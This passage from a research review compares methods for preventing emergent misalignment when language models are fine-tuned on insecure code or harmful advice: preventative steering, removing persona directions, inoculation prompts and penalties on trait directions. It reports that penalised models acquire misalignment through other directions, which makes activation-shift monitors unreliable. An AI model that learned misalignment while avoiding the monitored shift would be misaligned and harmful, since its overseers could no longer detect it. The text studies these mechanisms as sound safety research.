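Drake and Eberstadt also steered a 7-billion-parameter model toward misalignment while it learned to write insecure code. Afterwards it was no more misaligned than a model steered in a random direction. They take this as evidence that pushing along a direction during training can't install the trait, and that broad misalignment depends on the structure of the weight changes. But by their own account of compensation, steering toward the trait should install nothing, because it removes the need to learn it. The null result is therefore little evidence about whether a learned shift would be enough to produce the trait. Training on insecure code also causes hardly any misalignment in models of this size, and the test used only one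 seed.

It is still unclear why Nadaf's removal of the persona directions prevented misalignment while subtraction made it worse. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the effect depends on the type of data, and that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut to a task such as writing insecure code but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. However, removal worked for Nadaf even though the training data were openly harmful financial advice.

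A difference between the two operations offers a simpler explanation. Suppose the weights try to compensate by adding an extra amount d along the direction v, which has length 1. Under steering, the next layer receives

(h + d · v) − k · v

where k is the strength of the subtraction. The extra amount gets through, so training can profit from increasing d. Under removal, the next layer receives the activation without any component along v, whatever the value of d. Compensation achieves nothing, so training has no reason to attempt it along that direction. Nadaf notes that the filter also blocks the training signal that would otherwise pass back through the removed directions to earlier layers.

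This explanation is untested, because the experiments differ in model size and fine-tuning method as well as in data and operation. Applying both operations to the same model and dataset would show which difference matters.

Changing the training prompts can also reduce the pressure on a model to acquire a trait. In a technique called inoculation, researchers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour in the training answers expected, then omit that instruction when they use the model. Drake and Eberstadt told their LoRA model during training that the insecure code was for a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0%, and the shift along the misalignment direction fell close to zero. This is consistent with the shift causing the misaligned answers, but the new prompts could equally have removed a common cause of both. The model also learned less of the narrow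 behaviour, with the insecure share of its coherent code falling from 27.8% to 9.7%.

Other researchers have tried penalising movement along a trait direction, but a model can then acquire the trait without the corresponding shift. Nadaf recounts that Chen and colleagues added such a penalty to the training objective and that the model acquired the trait anyway, through other directions. In a similar experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. Preventative steering supplies the direction so that the model doesn't have to learn it, while a penalty leaves the pressure to learn the trait in place and discourages only one way of learning it. A trait shift is therefore least reliable as a warning in a model whose training has penalised that shift.
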